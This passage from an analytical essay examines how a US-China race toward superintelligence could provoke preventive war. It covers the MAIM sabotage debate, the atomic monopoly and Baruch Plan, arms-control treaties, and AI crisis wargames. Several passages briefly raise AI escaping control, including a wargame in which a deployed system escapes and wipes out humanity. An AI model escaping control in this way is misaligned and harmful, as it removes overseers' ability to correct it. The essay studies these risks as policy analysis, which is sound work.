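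Hendrycks and colleagues would solve this with inspections, which a state could demand under threat of sabotage. Abecassis objects that the reasoning is circular. A government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it can't get them unless its rival already believes the threat. It could break the circle by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, which would amount to blackmail and might provoke a wider conflict.

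Spies could fill part of the gap. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies already watch rivals' technology and cyber commands prepare to disrupt it. But Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warn in a RAND commentary on MAIM that poor intelligence could also lead a government to attack a project that was not a threat. One reply is that any race to superintelligence would involve the same danger. That is largely true, but a government whose doctrine already tells it to sabotage suspicious projects would be more ready to act on faulty intelligence.

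Abecassis would set the threshold much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. These are easier to observe and would leave more time to respond. But states would give up most further progress in AI, including uses that pose no danger. An early threshold would also deter a government only if it believed its rival would fight over a data centre.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

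Sabotage might only slow a project down. Developers monitor training closely and keep earlier copies of the model, so they could undo much of the damage. Abecassis also cites Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium-enrichment programme but probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied and has many owners, so an attacker would find it harder to damage most of it before someone noticed. In crisis simulations that Abecassis has taken part in, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them.

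Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could spread its computing over many sites, hide some of it or move it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that all this would take time and money, so even a state that went ahead despite the threat would progress more slowly. They also argue that fortifying data centres and refusing inspections would reveal a state's intentions, because it would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. That inference is weak, because a government that merely feared sabotage would also fortify its data centres.

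The example of the divided prize gives an estimate of what a delay is worth. One more year of equal power gives the declining state a share of 0.5 instead of 0.1, a gain of 0.4. If a nuclear exchange would be a loss of 100, a government should accept no more than a 0.4 percent chance of causing one to gain that year. Destroying data centres could gain much more time, since building one takes from 1.25 to 5.5 years, based on the figures in Sytsma's study. A four-year delay would be worth 1.6, but a missile strike is also far more likely than covert disruption to start a war.

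A state might also keep racing because it had little to lose. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr observe that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having a rival destroy it. If a project costs 1 and success is worth 10, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage is more than 90 percent likely to succeed, and no method short of large-scale war looks that reliable. Abecassis concludes that under MAIM, states would need to threaten punishment beyond the loss of the project, which would make MAIM more dangerous.

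Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. If rivals reserve their strongest responses for the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, a state may choose slower, safer methods. This more modest aim is easier to defend, but rivals must still be able to tell which method a developer is using.

### The danger of escalation

A state that sabotaged a nuclear power's AI would have to consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could make China more afraid of nuclear war by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, while protecting its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call that strategy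 risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) without agreed limits.

Hendrycks and Khoja use an American threat to show that a vague warning can prevent cyberattacks on important infrastructure. But if it can, it should also discourage cyberattacks on important data centres, which would make the threat of sabotage less believable.

Covert action might avoid this problem, because a victim can't easily punish an attack it can't trace. Wildeford and Delaney count poor attribution as a weakness of MAIM, since nuclear deterrence depends on knowing whom to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM depends less on attribution, because a country loses its project whether or not it knows who sabotaged it. But a victim that couldn't identify the attacker might blame the wrong country, and it couldn't negotiate an end to the attacks.

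Hendrycks and Khoja also defend sabotage more broadly as self-defence, because they consider an attempt to dominate the world with superintelligence an act of aggression. Most governments today regard training an AI model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the stakes, as happened with nuclear strategy. But Stuxnet and the later American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme are less encouraging precedents than they seem, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. An attack on American or Chinese AI would test whether a nuclear power would respond with as much restraint as Iran did.

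Countries other than the United States and China could make escalation more likely. Russia has little chance of winning an AI race, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in that position might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's models. An agreement between only the United States and China would not remove this danger, and might increase it if Russia expected them to reach superintelligence together.

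### Whether speed makes an attack more likely

Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House collection that the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. Governments then can't tell how capable their rivals are or what they intend, so they assume the worst. Kreps compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten the period of uncertainty, as long as rivals could observe that progress.

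Kreps also expects AGI to help prevent wars. It could forecast how a blockade would affect an economy or how an opponent would interpret a military exercise. Rival governments could run their own systems but agree on assumptions and testing methods, so that both sides would expect similar results from a given action.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that the danger comes from speed. Developers already face competitive pressure to cut corners on safety, and Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The Cold War powers had years to develop the ideas, hotlines and habits that kept nuclear deterrence fairly stable. With AI, the situation might change in weeks, and a worried government might attack based on incomplete information. Brundage also fears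 a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to one another faster than commanders can intervene.

Better information would not solve the problem Fearon described, although Kreps is convincing about misunderstandings. In the example of the divided prize, the declining state attacks because it correctly foresees its decline. A clearer view of a rival's progress could turn a vague worry into a reason to act. Rapid progress would also make the shift in power steeper. When the declining state's chances of winning fell gradually over ten years, a war cost of 1.5 was enough to preserve peace, compared with 3.1 when they fell after one year.

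Extremely fast progress might avert a preventive war by leaving a rival no time to attack, but it would leave equally little time to correct a dangerous AI system. In Kreps's account, most of the stabilising effect comes from openness, which would also be possible if progress were slower. Kreps assumes that governments would allow moderate openness, but concedes that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by revealing its progress while its rival kept its own secret.

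The two also disagree about when AGI will come. In the essay, Kreps estimates that it is 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a very long period of uncertainty. If Brundage is closer to the truth, that period will be short even if no one deliberately speeds up development.

### Three ways to discourage an attack

Mueller sorts the ways to discourage a preventive attack into three groups: making it likely to fail, making it harmful to the attacker and making peace more attractive. A government would probably use all three, but some measures make others less effective.

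The approach Mueller calls "protect and preempt" uses defences, concealment and spare capacity to make an attack unlikely to succeed. A state has to pay for these in advance, even if nobody attacks, and an attacker may need only one weak point. In the United States, private companies own most of the infrastructure and may resist measures that slow them down. The "preempt" part means striking first at the rival's ability to attack, which could start the war it is meant to prevent.

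Under "threaten and respond", a state promises to punish an attacker. American and Chinese nuclear weapons probably already discourage large strikes on either country's AI industry. Threats work less well against small or secret attacks, because nobody expects a nuclear response to minor sabotage. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI project might not deter an attack, because a state that was losing the race could be glad to see both projects destroyed.

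"Reassure and reward" aims to make a rival less afraid of what will happen if it does not attack. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because its leaders saw their alternatives as worse. A leading state could share some technology, let rivals see more of its work, or leave its AI industry open to attack as a sign that it did not intend to dominate. Promises of future benefits have the weakness Fearon identified, so Mueller favours rewards that continue only while both sides behave well. In the ten-year example, a reward that raised the declining state's later share from 0.1 to 0.3 would lower the cost needed to prevent war from 3.1 to 1.3.

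A state can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable to reassure its rival. Sharing technology might make an opponent less hostile but more capable of attacking. Better ways to trace cyberattacks don't have this drawback, and spare capacity usually doesn't threaten anyone. The resilience strategy of Frelinger and Mueller builds on such measures and adds defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Like Winter-Levy and Lalwani, Mueller advises officials not to talk up AI's military promise, but companies seeking investment have strong reasons to do so.

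Mazarr's essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* offers a similar alternative to MAIM, based on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. This approach would avoid making attack a normal tool of policy. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that wary rivals will not accept voluntary limits unless they can detect and stop cheating. Some threat may therefore remain under any agreement, but the two governments would not have to start with one.

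### Taiwan

Taiwan is where the AI race could most easily add to an existing danger of war. China claims the island, and the United States has deliberately left unclear whether it would fight to defend it. A blockade or invasion could cut off the supply of Taiwanese chips and slow American AI without an attack on American soil.

This gives China a possible reason to act against Taiwan beyond its territorial claim. The loss might last about as long as it takes to build a new chip factory, which Sytsma puts at 2.5 to 6.5 years. But existing chips would keep working, so the country with more of them would keep its advantage for a time. The wider economic damage would also hurt China, and a war over Taiwan could bring in American forces and carry its own risk of nuclear escalation. Acting against Taiwan would be a slow and extremely dangerous way to stop an AI project. More plausibly, fear of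 American AI would push Beijing into a move it was already considering for other reasons.

Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either country might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions, even if AI had not caused the war. The taboo against striking data centres would matter much less in such a war.

Moving chip production elsewhere would protect the United States against a blockade. It could also worry Beijing while the new plants were being built, because China would be losing a way to slow its rival. The declining state in Fearon's argument similarly loses its chance to fight on equal terms. If China learned to make equally good chips at home, it would have less reason to fear falling behind. But Brundage warns that two separate supply chains would make it harder to check how many chips each country had.

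## What earlier technologies did to the balance of power

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for just over four years, from the Trinity test on July 16, 1945 to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949. Many people thought the bomb could let one country dominate the world. The American monopoly is the closest precedent for a state reaching superintelligence first, though older technologies and later treaties also bear on whether racing is worthwhile.

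### The atomic monopoly

American experts badly misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* traces their forecasts. Over three months in 1945, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, estimated that a rival would need 7 to 10 years to build a bomb, then 5 to 20, then 15 to 20. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated about five years. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. "Five years" remained a popular answer as time passed, partly because forecasters rarely specified whether they meant a working reactor, a test or a stockpile.

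Groves predicted the timing of the Soviet bomb less accurately than most physicists, although he had more secret information. He knew that his organisation had quietly gained control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and he thought the war had left the Soviet economy too weak to build a nuclear industry. Both obstacles slowed the Soviets, but prospectors found that uranium was fairly common once they looked, and Stalin could force a poor country to put the bomb ahead of everything else. An American official who counts on export controls to preserve a lead in AI could make a similar mistake. Advanced chips can't be mined as uranium can, so the controls might work better than the uranium monopoly did, but a frightened government may spend far more on a substitute than it would in normal times.

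Soviet spies shortened the US nuclear monopoly, but not by much. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, estimates that they sped up the Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) reports that the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov thought they saved one or two years at most. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Klaus Fuchs, the most important spy at Los Alamos. Without espionage, the monopoly might have lasted five or six years. The first Soviet bomb was almost a copy of the Trinity device, but Soviet engineers still had to build the reactors and make the plutonium, whereas a stolen AI model would be ready to run.

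Secrecy helped reveal the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that British and American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin to warn him. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Toby Ord, who concludes that the key ideas behind advanced AI would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos. Rival teams would then stay close behind, so a developer that left its safety research until the last stage would have very little time for it.

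### How little the monopoly bought

For most of its four-year nuclear monopoly, the United States had few bombs. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on the period, the country had 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In 1948, a crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year and ordered a practice attack, no crew hit its target.

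The Wilson Center's *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?* observes that American leaders hardly needed to threaten anyone, because possession of the bomb implied the threat. Even so, in June 1948 Stalin cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin, hoping to prevent the creation of a West German state. He limited the blockade by leaving the air corridors open and letting some trade into the city continue, and he ended it in 1949 without getting what he wanted. He had already withdrawn Soviet forces from Iran under pressure and dropped a request to occupy part of Japan.

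The chapter argues that fear of the bomb contributed to this caution, though it concedes there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered a nuclear response when they planned the blockade. It quotes the historian David Holloway, who thinks the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in using force but also less willing to compromise, for fear of seeming weak. The bomb may have deterred a war, but it did not let Washington dictate terms. If a state used superintelligence to press its rivals, they might also refuse to compromise.

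The effect of a longer monopoly is harder to judge. The American stockpile more than tripled in the monopoly's last year. By 1953, when the CIA had expected the first Soviet test, the United States had more than a thousand bombs, although alarm at the actual test in 1949 drove some of that growth. Stalin might have been less stubborn if he had faced a thousand bombs and had none himself. The American experience is therefore better evidence about a short lead than a long one, and it is weak evidence about AI if the leading country could copy its new weapon in days instead of assembling it by hand.

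Some Americans wanted to attack before the monopoly ended. Soon after the war, Groves argued that the United States should destroy the atomic plants of any country, except a firm ally, that tried to build a bomb. In 1950, after the Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for a war to compel peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech, and the Air Force suspended a general who had boasted that he could destroy the Soviet bomb programme within a week. NSC 68, the main planning document of that year, considered preventive war and rejected it.

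The military case for preventive war was weak. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that in 1946 the United States had the cores for fewer than a dozen bombs, while planners estimated that it would need about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union. The Red Army could have overrun most of continental Europe in two to six months. NSC 68 also stated that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The American nuclear monopoly shows that a government can foresee a rival's rise and still choose not to fight, despite the danger that theories of preventive war predict. But American leaders also thought the monopoly would last several more years, and their weapons could not have defeated the Soviet Union. A leader with better weapons and a more accurate forecast might decide differently.

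### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly under certain conditions. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and oversee all nuclear research and production. Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, made its terms much tougher. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes the two most important changes: no permanent member of the Security Council could veto penalties for cheating, and the United States would begin destroying its bombs only after the system was in place. The Soviet Union proposed instead that all countries disarm first and set up controls afterwards.

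The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviets to stop their own programme and admit foreign inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet proposal would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs without knowing whether the Soviets were secretly building some. Stalin had ordered a crash programme as soon as the war ended. Every agreement that requires a leader and a follower to give up different things has this problem of who goes first, and splitting the exchange into small steps reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

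Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in the plan. Oppenheimer, the main author of the committee's report, later criticised Washington for working through the United Nations instead of talking directly to the Soviet leadership.

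The plan also depended on its designers' mistaken belief that uranium was rare enough for one authority to control. By the 1950s geologists knew that it wasn't, so even a signed agreement would have needed redesigning within a decade. An AI agreement based on counting chips would have the same weakness if developers learned to build dangerous systems with far fewer of them.

Boudreaux and colleagues, in another study that Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. This is a problem for Anthropic's argument that the United States should first secure a large lead over China and then negotiate about safety. In 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and no agreement followed. The major limits on American and Soviet nuclear forces came about 25 years later, when each side could destroy the other. One failed negotiation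 with Stalin can't prove that negotiating from strength never works, but it is a reason not to assume that it will.

Zaidi and Dafoe list several ways in which AI differs from early nuclear technology. AI already has great economic value, while that of nuclear technology was still unclear. Everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, but the dangers of AI can still sound far-fetched. They also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating. There is no obvious point at which a country has enough AI, so even two governments that trusted each other might not know where to stop.

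### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

Unlike the bomb, which had one purpose, AI has many uses and may have more in common with steam power or electricity. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because they change most parts of an economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of the usual theory, in which a great power rises through a near-monopoly on innovation in a few leading industries. Jeffrey Ding uses three industrial revolutions to argue in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the advantage goes instead to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy.

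| Period | What the usual theory emphasises | What Ding thinks decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | British dominance of new industries such as textiles | Britain spread mechanisation across many industries |
| Second Industrial Revolution | German breakthroughs in chemicals | The United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts, and overtook Britain |
| Third Industrial Revolution | Japanese strength in consumer electronics | The United States spread computers more widely and kept its lead |

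A few brilliant inventors can start an industry, but a country must educate many ordinary engineers to install and adapt a new technology in other industries. In Britain, many of these engineers attended night lectures at mechanics' institutes. In the computer age, American universities set up computer science degrees. Ding therefore thinks that Washington worries too much about keeping discoveries from China, and that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI because more of its workers have the relevant skills.

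In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) largely accept that earlier writers paid too much attention to invention, but doubt that Ding's theory can guide policy. Drezner objects that a general-purpose technology is much easier to recognise afterwards than in advance, and that the benefits arrive decades later, after the politicians who would have to pay for them have left office. Ding replies that patent records can help identify such technologies early, and that leaders can at least use the theory to see what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students.

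Japan is the most disputed case. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen consider it strong evidence for Ding's theory, because the usual theory predicted a Japanese rise that didn't happen. David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because it had far fewer people, and blames its slow growth since 1990 on its failure to reform. With about half the American population, Japan would have needed twice the American output per person to match the American economy, while China, with about four times the population, needs only a quarter. Ding answers that the Japanese challenge was real, because Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the size of the American one in the early 1990s, while China's is now at about 65 percent. Both can be right about Japan, because three revolutions are too few to separate the effects of education, population and politics.

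If Ding is right, being a few months ahead in the best AI models matters less than advocates of racing suppose. But his theory is about economic strength over decades and hardly applies to a sudden military breakthrough. Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. The supply of trained engineers was the bottleneck in all three revolutions. If AI systems could do the engineers' work, a country with plenty of chips and electricity might need only years to catch up with one that had spent generations building up skills.

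### The Dreadnought race and the causes of war

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster than any other battleship and carried many more heavy guns. It made all earlier battleships obsolete, and Britain owned more of those than anyone else. Germany had been far behind, but it could now compete from a position much closer to Britain's. A breakthrough in AI could have the same effect if it made the leader's stock of chips or its older methods less valuable.

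Both countries then built as fast as they could afford to. In 1909, fears of secret German construction, which turned out to be exaggerated, led Britain to order eight of the new ships in one year. By 1912 Germany was shifting money to its army, and in 1914 Britain had 29 dreadnoughts to Germany's 17 by one common count. Britain had won the race, but the two countries still went to war. Their naval rivalry had helped push Britain towards France and Russia, but competition between the continental armies probably did more to cause the war, which began with a crisis in the Balkans.

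Political scientists disagree about whether arms races cause wars. In 1979 Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes involving great powers since 1816. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that Wallace had counted each world war once for every pair of countries fighting. Paul Diehl used different counting rules in 1983 and found that about a quarter of disputes after a mutual build-up ended in war. Susan Sample later found that arms races made escalation more likely before 1945, but not clearly afterwards, when nuclear weapons had made war between great powers much more dangerous.

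Even a strong correlation between arms build-ups and war would not prove that build-ups cause war, because governments that expect a war will arm for it. Charles Glaser, another political scientist, argues that a build-up can be a reasonable response to real danger, for instance when attacking is easier than defending. Many build-ups were nevertheless poorly matched to the threat, wasting money and worsening relations.

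It is also unclear how closely rivals respond to each other. War on the Rocks describes three Cold War studies prompted by concern that the idea of action and reaction had misled American nuclear policy. In 1979 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Congress that the Soviet Union built more weapons whether the United States built up or cut back. If China's AI programme worked that way, unilateral American restraint would achieve little. An agreement might still work, since the Soviet Union accepted limits when the United States did too.

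A state can also race against a rival that is barely competing. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build the atomic bomb feared a German one. But Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942 because it would take three or four years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). The article accepts that the American effort was reasonable given what people knew in 1942. But the effort hastened both the American bomb and the Soviet one, which relied on stolen American research. Racing against a rival that is barely competing would be an even easier mistake to make with AI, because a government or company can fake progress in software more easily than it can fake a battleship.

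### Two treaties, one of them broken in secret

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 shows that great powers can agree to leave themselves vulnerable. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile-defence sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. Two years later they cut this to one site each. Each side used satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

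The Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials insisted it was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 they conceded that it was a violation and agreed to dismantle it. It had never gone into operation. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build new missile defences.

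This success was limited. Missile defences were expensive and worked badly, so both sides gave up little by forgoing them, and both went on to add thousands of offensive warheads. Limits on AI would require states to give up much more, and satellites could not verify compliance as easily as they can spot a radar the size of a large building.

The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, is the discouraging case. It banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale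 of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992.

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, but the Soviets still feared falling behind. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists that fear among the Cold War panics to which secrecy contributed. If a country stopped developing advanced AI but could not prove it, its restraint might have no effect on other countries.

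In the model by Abraham and colleagues, restraint depends on whether each side can notice cheating and respond before the contest is over. American satellites detected the Krasnoyarsk radar before it was useful, but the Soviet biological weapons programme ran for most of two decades. AI resembles biology in that the same equipment serves peaceful and military purposes, but a large training run would be harder to hide than a few fermenters in a drug factory because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. Cheating on AI could also do more damage, because a secret lead in superintelligence might change the balance of power. The Soviet biological programme never did, because the United States had nuclear weapons to fall back on.

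### What historical analogies can establish

Hatz reviews 43 works and finds that most do not depend on AI and nuclear technology being closely alike. Some writers borrow concepts such as deterrence, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for MAIM. Others look for policies to avoid, or use the Acheson-Lilienthal report to show that governments have seriously considered ideas that now sound extreme. Hatz thinks the differences can be as useful as the similarities, because they can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

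That is a fair defence of studying the precedents, but it makes the analogy impossible to refute, because the comparison counts as instructive whether or not a nuclear policy would suit AI. Precedents are more useful against sweeping claims. A single case can refute the idea that a monopoly always brings obedience, or that rivals never accept limits on a powerful technology, though it can't show how often either happens. Hatz also observes that researchers' favourite precedents have moved from the discovery of fission to later treaties and regulators as AI has advanced, so a lesson may be out of date by the time anyone works it out.

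The main limit of comparing AI with earlier technologies is that none of them could speed up its own invention or escape control by itself. Machine tools helped to make better machine tools, but people designed them. Owning an atomic bomb did not help physicists invent the next one, so the American lead did not compound. Anthrax escaped from a laboratory at Sverdlovsk, but bacteria can't plan or hide from the people trying to contain them. The Modern War Institute notes that even the doomsday device people feared in the Cold War was a rudimentary object without a will of its own.

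The United States gained disappointingly little from its atomic monopoly, but the first state to build superintelligence might gain far more if AI can rapidly improve itself. That state could also lose more if AI can escape control, since the United States had to worry about others getting the bomb but not about its own bombs acting independently.

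## What players do in simulated AI crises

People can use tabletop exercises to act out crises that have no historical precedent. Players take the parts of governments, companies or officials in an invented crisis and decide what to do. Someone then works out the consequences, and the next turn begins. Armed forces have long trained officers this way, and by the 1960s analysts were using such games to study nuclear catastrophes.

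Whoever decides the consequences of the players' choices has as much influence as the players. Suppose the American team orders a cyberattack on a Chinese data centre. Nobody can know whether it would succeed, so a facilitator might compare the two teams' hacking strength, set the chance of success at 60 percent and roll a die. If the attack works, the facilitator also decides whether it sets China back a week or a year. Some exercises use a scoring table or a group of neutral judges instead. In the simplest exercises, the players only give advice, and the story continues the same way whatever they advise.

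Governments play such games too. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, started a planning process in 2022 that brought officials from several departments to the White House Situation Room. They played out American and Chinese moves to see how an AI race might unfold. The details are classified, so the public evidence comes from researchers' games.

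### Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing the game Intelligence Rising in the late 2010s. It has four teams, two playing governments (usually the United States and China) and two playing technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. A turn represents two years. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among branches of a fixed tree of technologies. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others are doing, and they can keep their actions secret. The facilitator then resolves everything at once, taking into account each team's budget and military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

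"Radically transformative AI" is at the top of the tree. This category includes AGI, and the designers compare it to farming and the steam engine. When a team deploys it, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their effort into making AI more capable. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a team about to deploy the chance to wait, but no team delayed because of an imminent danger.

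This is more striking because many of the players should have been more cautious than average. Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, where worry about AI is common, and in at least 25 games more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. On the other hand, a game lasted about four and a half hours, and a team that waited on the last turn probably had no later turn in which to benefit. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, restraint holds only while each side has a future to protect, so it would not hold in a game with a known end. Players sometimes paused earlier, before anyone had reached AGI, and those games often ended better.

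Theft was even more common than racing. In almost every game, at least one team stole AI models or research secrets, and the victims often found out only near the end. Some teams signed a treaty against further advances and secretly kept making them. The facilitators found that building up ordinary military power destabilised the game less than building up hacking power, possibly because everyone could see the military build-up but not the hacking one.

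In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI. These attacks were often joint cyber operations by a government and its national company. A few games ended in nuclear war or came close to it, with at least one side using nuclear weapons. Rivals attacked even when the leader had worked hard on safety, because they feared living permanently under the leader's values. In about a third of the more recent games, the need for chips was the main reason for Chinese action against Taiwan, which included seizing the island's chip factories. Losing those factories slowed the American teams but did not stop them.

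This fits the theory that an expected shift in power can cause a preventive attack. The facilitators came away much more worried about a war over AI. They also came to think each side would need a guarantee that it could keep its own form of government if the other reached transformative AI first. With such a guarantee, they would prefer a Chinese victory to a catastrophe. They concede that they do not know how to make the winner keep its promise, the same difficulty Fearon describes.

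#### Agreements and cheating

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly. In those games, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and told it how hard cheating would be given the effort the parties had put into verification. Usually at least one party cheated, which can happen even when most parties are honest. If each of four parties independently had a five-in-six chance of complying, at least one would still cheat in more than half the games. An agreement among many parties therefore needs some way to survive a single violation.

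Teams that began negotiating only in the final turns usually failed to find terms that both governments could accept. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. American elections, which the game holds every two turns, often disrupted these efforts, especially when a Republican president succeeded a Democrat. That result may reflect the players more than the parties, since even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

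#### What the rules put in

Some of the findings follow from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would outpace governments unless governments acted early, and unsurprisingly, governments usually fell behind. The rules also make the danger grow with the number of racers, because teams that deploy transformative AI on the same turn each roll separately for safety, and one failure means a bad ending for everyone. If each system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 81 percent with two deployments and 66 percent with four.

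Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that several teams often reached transformative AI together, so nobody won outright. But each turn lasts two years, so a company that finished in the first month would count as tying with a rival that finished in the last. Because the game can barely register a lead of months, the result can't be used against Aschenbrenner's claim that such a lead could be decisive.

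The paper reports other weaknesses. Its three facilitators helped design the game, decided what happened in it and wrote up the lessons. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The game also gives small start-ups no lasting role, although some came to lead the field.

TIME watched 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers play a game in Paris. The American team cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, announced that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. He also warned the players that, without safety research, an AI catastrophe was only a matter of time. They kept racing, and in the game's 2027 one team deployed a system without being sure it was safe, and the system escaped and wiped out humanity. Gruetzemacher told TIME he wanted players to leave with a "more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong".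 Because the game was designed to teach that lesson, its outcome is weak evidence that the lesson is true. The game is better evidence about how the players behave, since they went on distrusting each other after hearing the warning.

### RAND's crisis exercises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the shorter format of RAND's Day After AGI exercises. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours with no preparation. In the main version, they play the president's senior security advisers, who hear a briefing on a crisis and recommend a response. A second briefing then advances the scenario, and they advise the president again while notetakers record the discussion.

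Rich Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about the first year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now gives a total in the hundreds. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. The designers mainly want to learn what information, capabilities and plans officials would wish they had.

#### Two Moonshots

Predd and colleagues ran six sessions of the scenario most relevant to a race with China. In the first briefing, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

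Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they took options that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Those who worried more about China than about AI recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's, while those who worried more about AI would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

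All the players had heard the same briefing, so their choice to race, disrupt or talk depended on beliefs they brought with them or formed in the room, and they could not test those beliefs. They wanted the government to be able to judge whether China's schedule was realistic, whether the company really had AGI, and how long any advantage would last. In the mathematical models, whether restraint is stable depends on the same unknowns. Given identical intelligence, different sets of advisers might tell a president to race or to negotiate.

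When players did favour speed, they often proposed ordinary measures that a rival could still see as racing. These included more investment, looser energy regulation and access for AI companies to government data, some of it classified.

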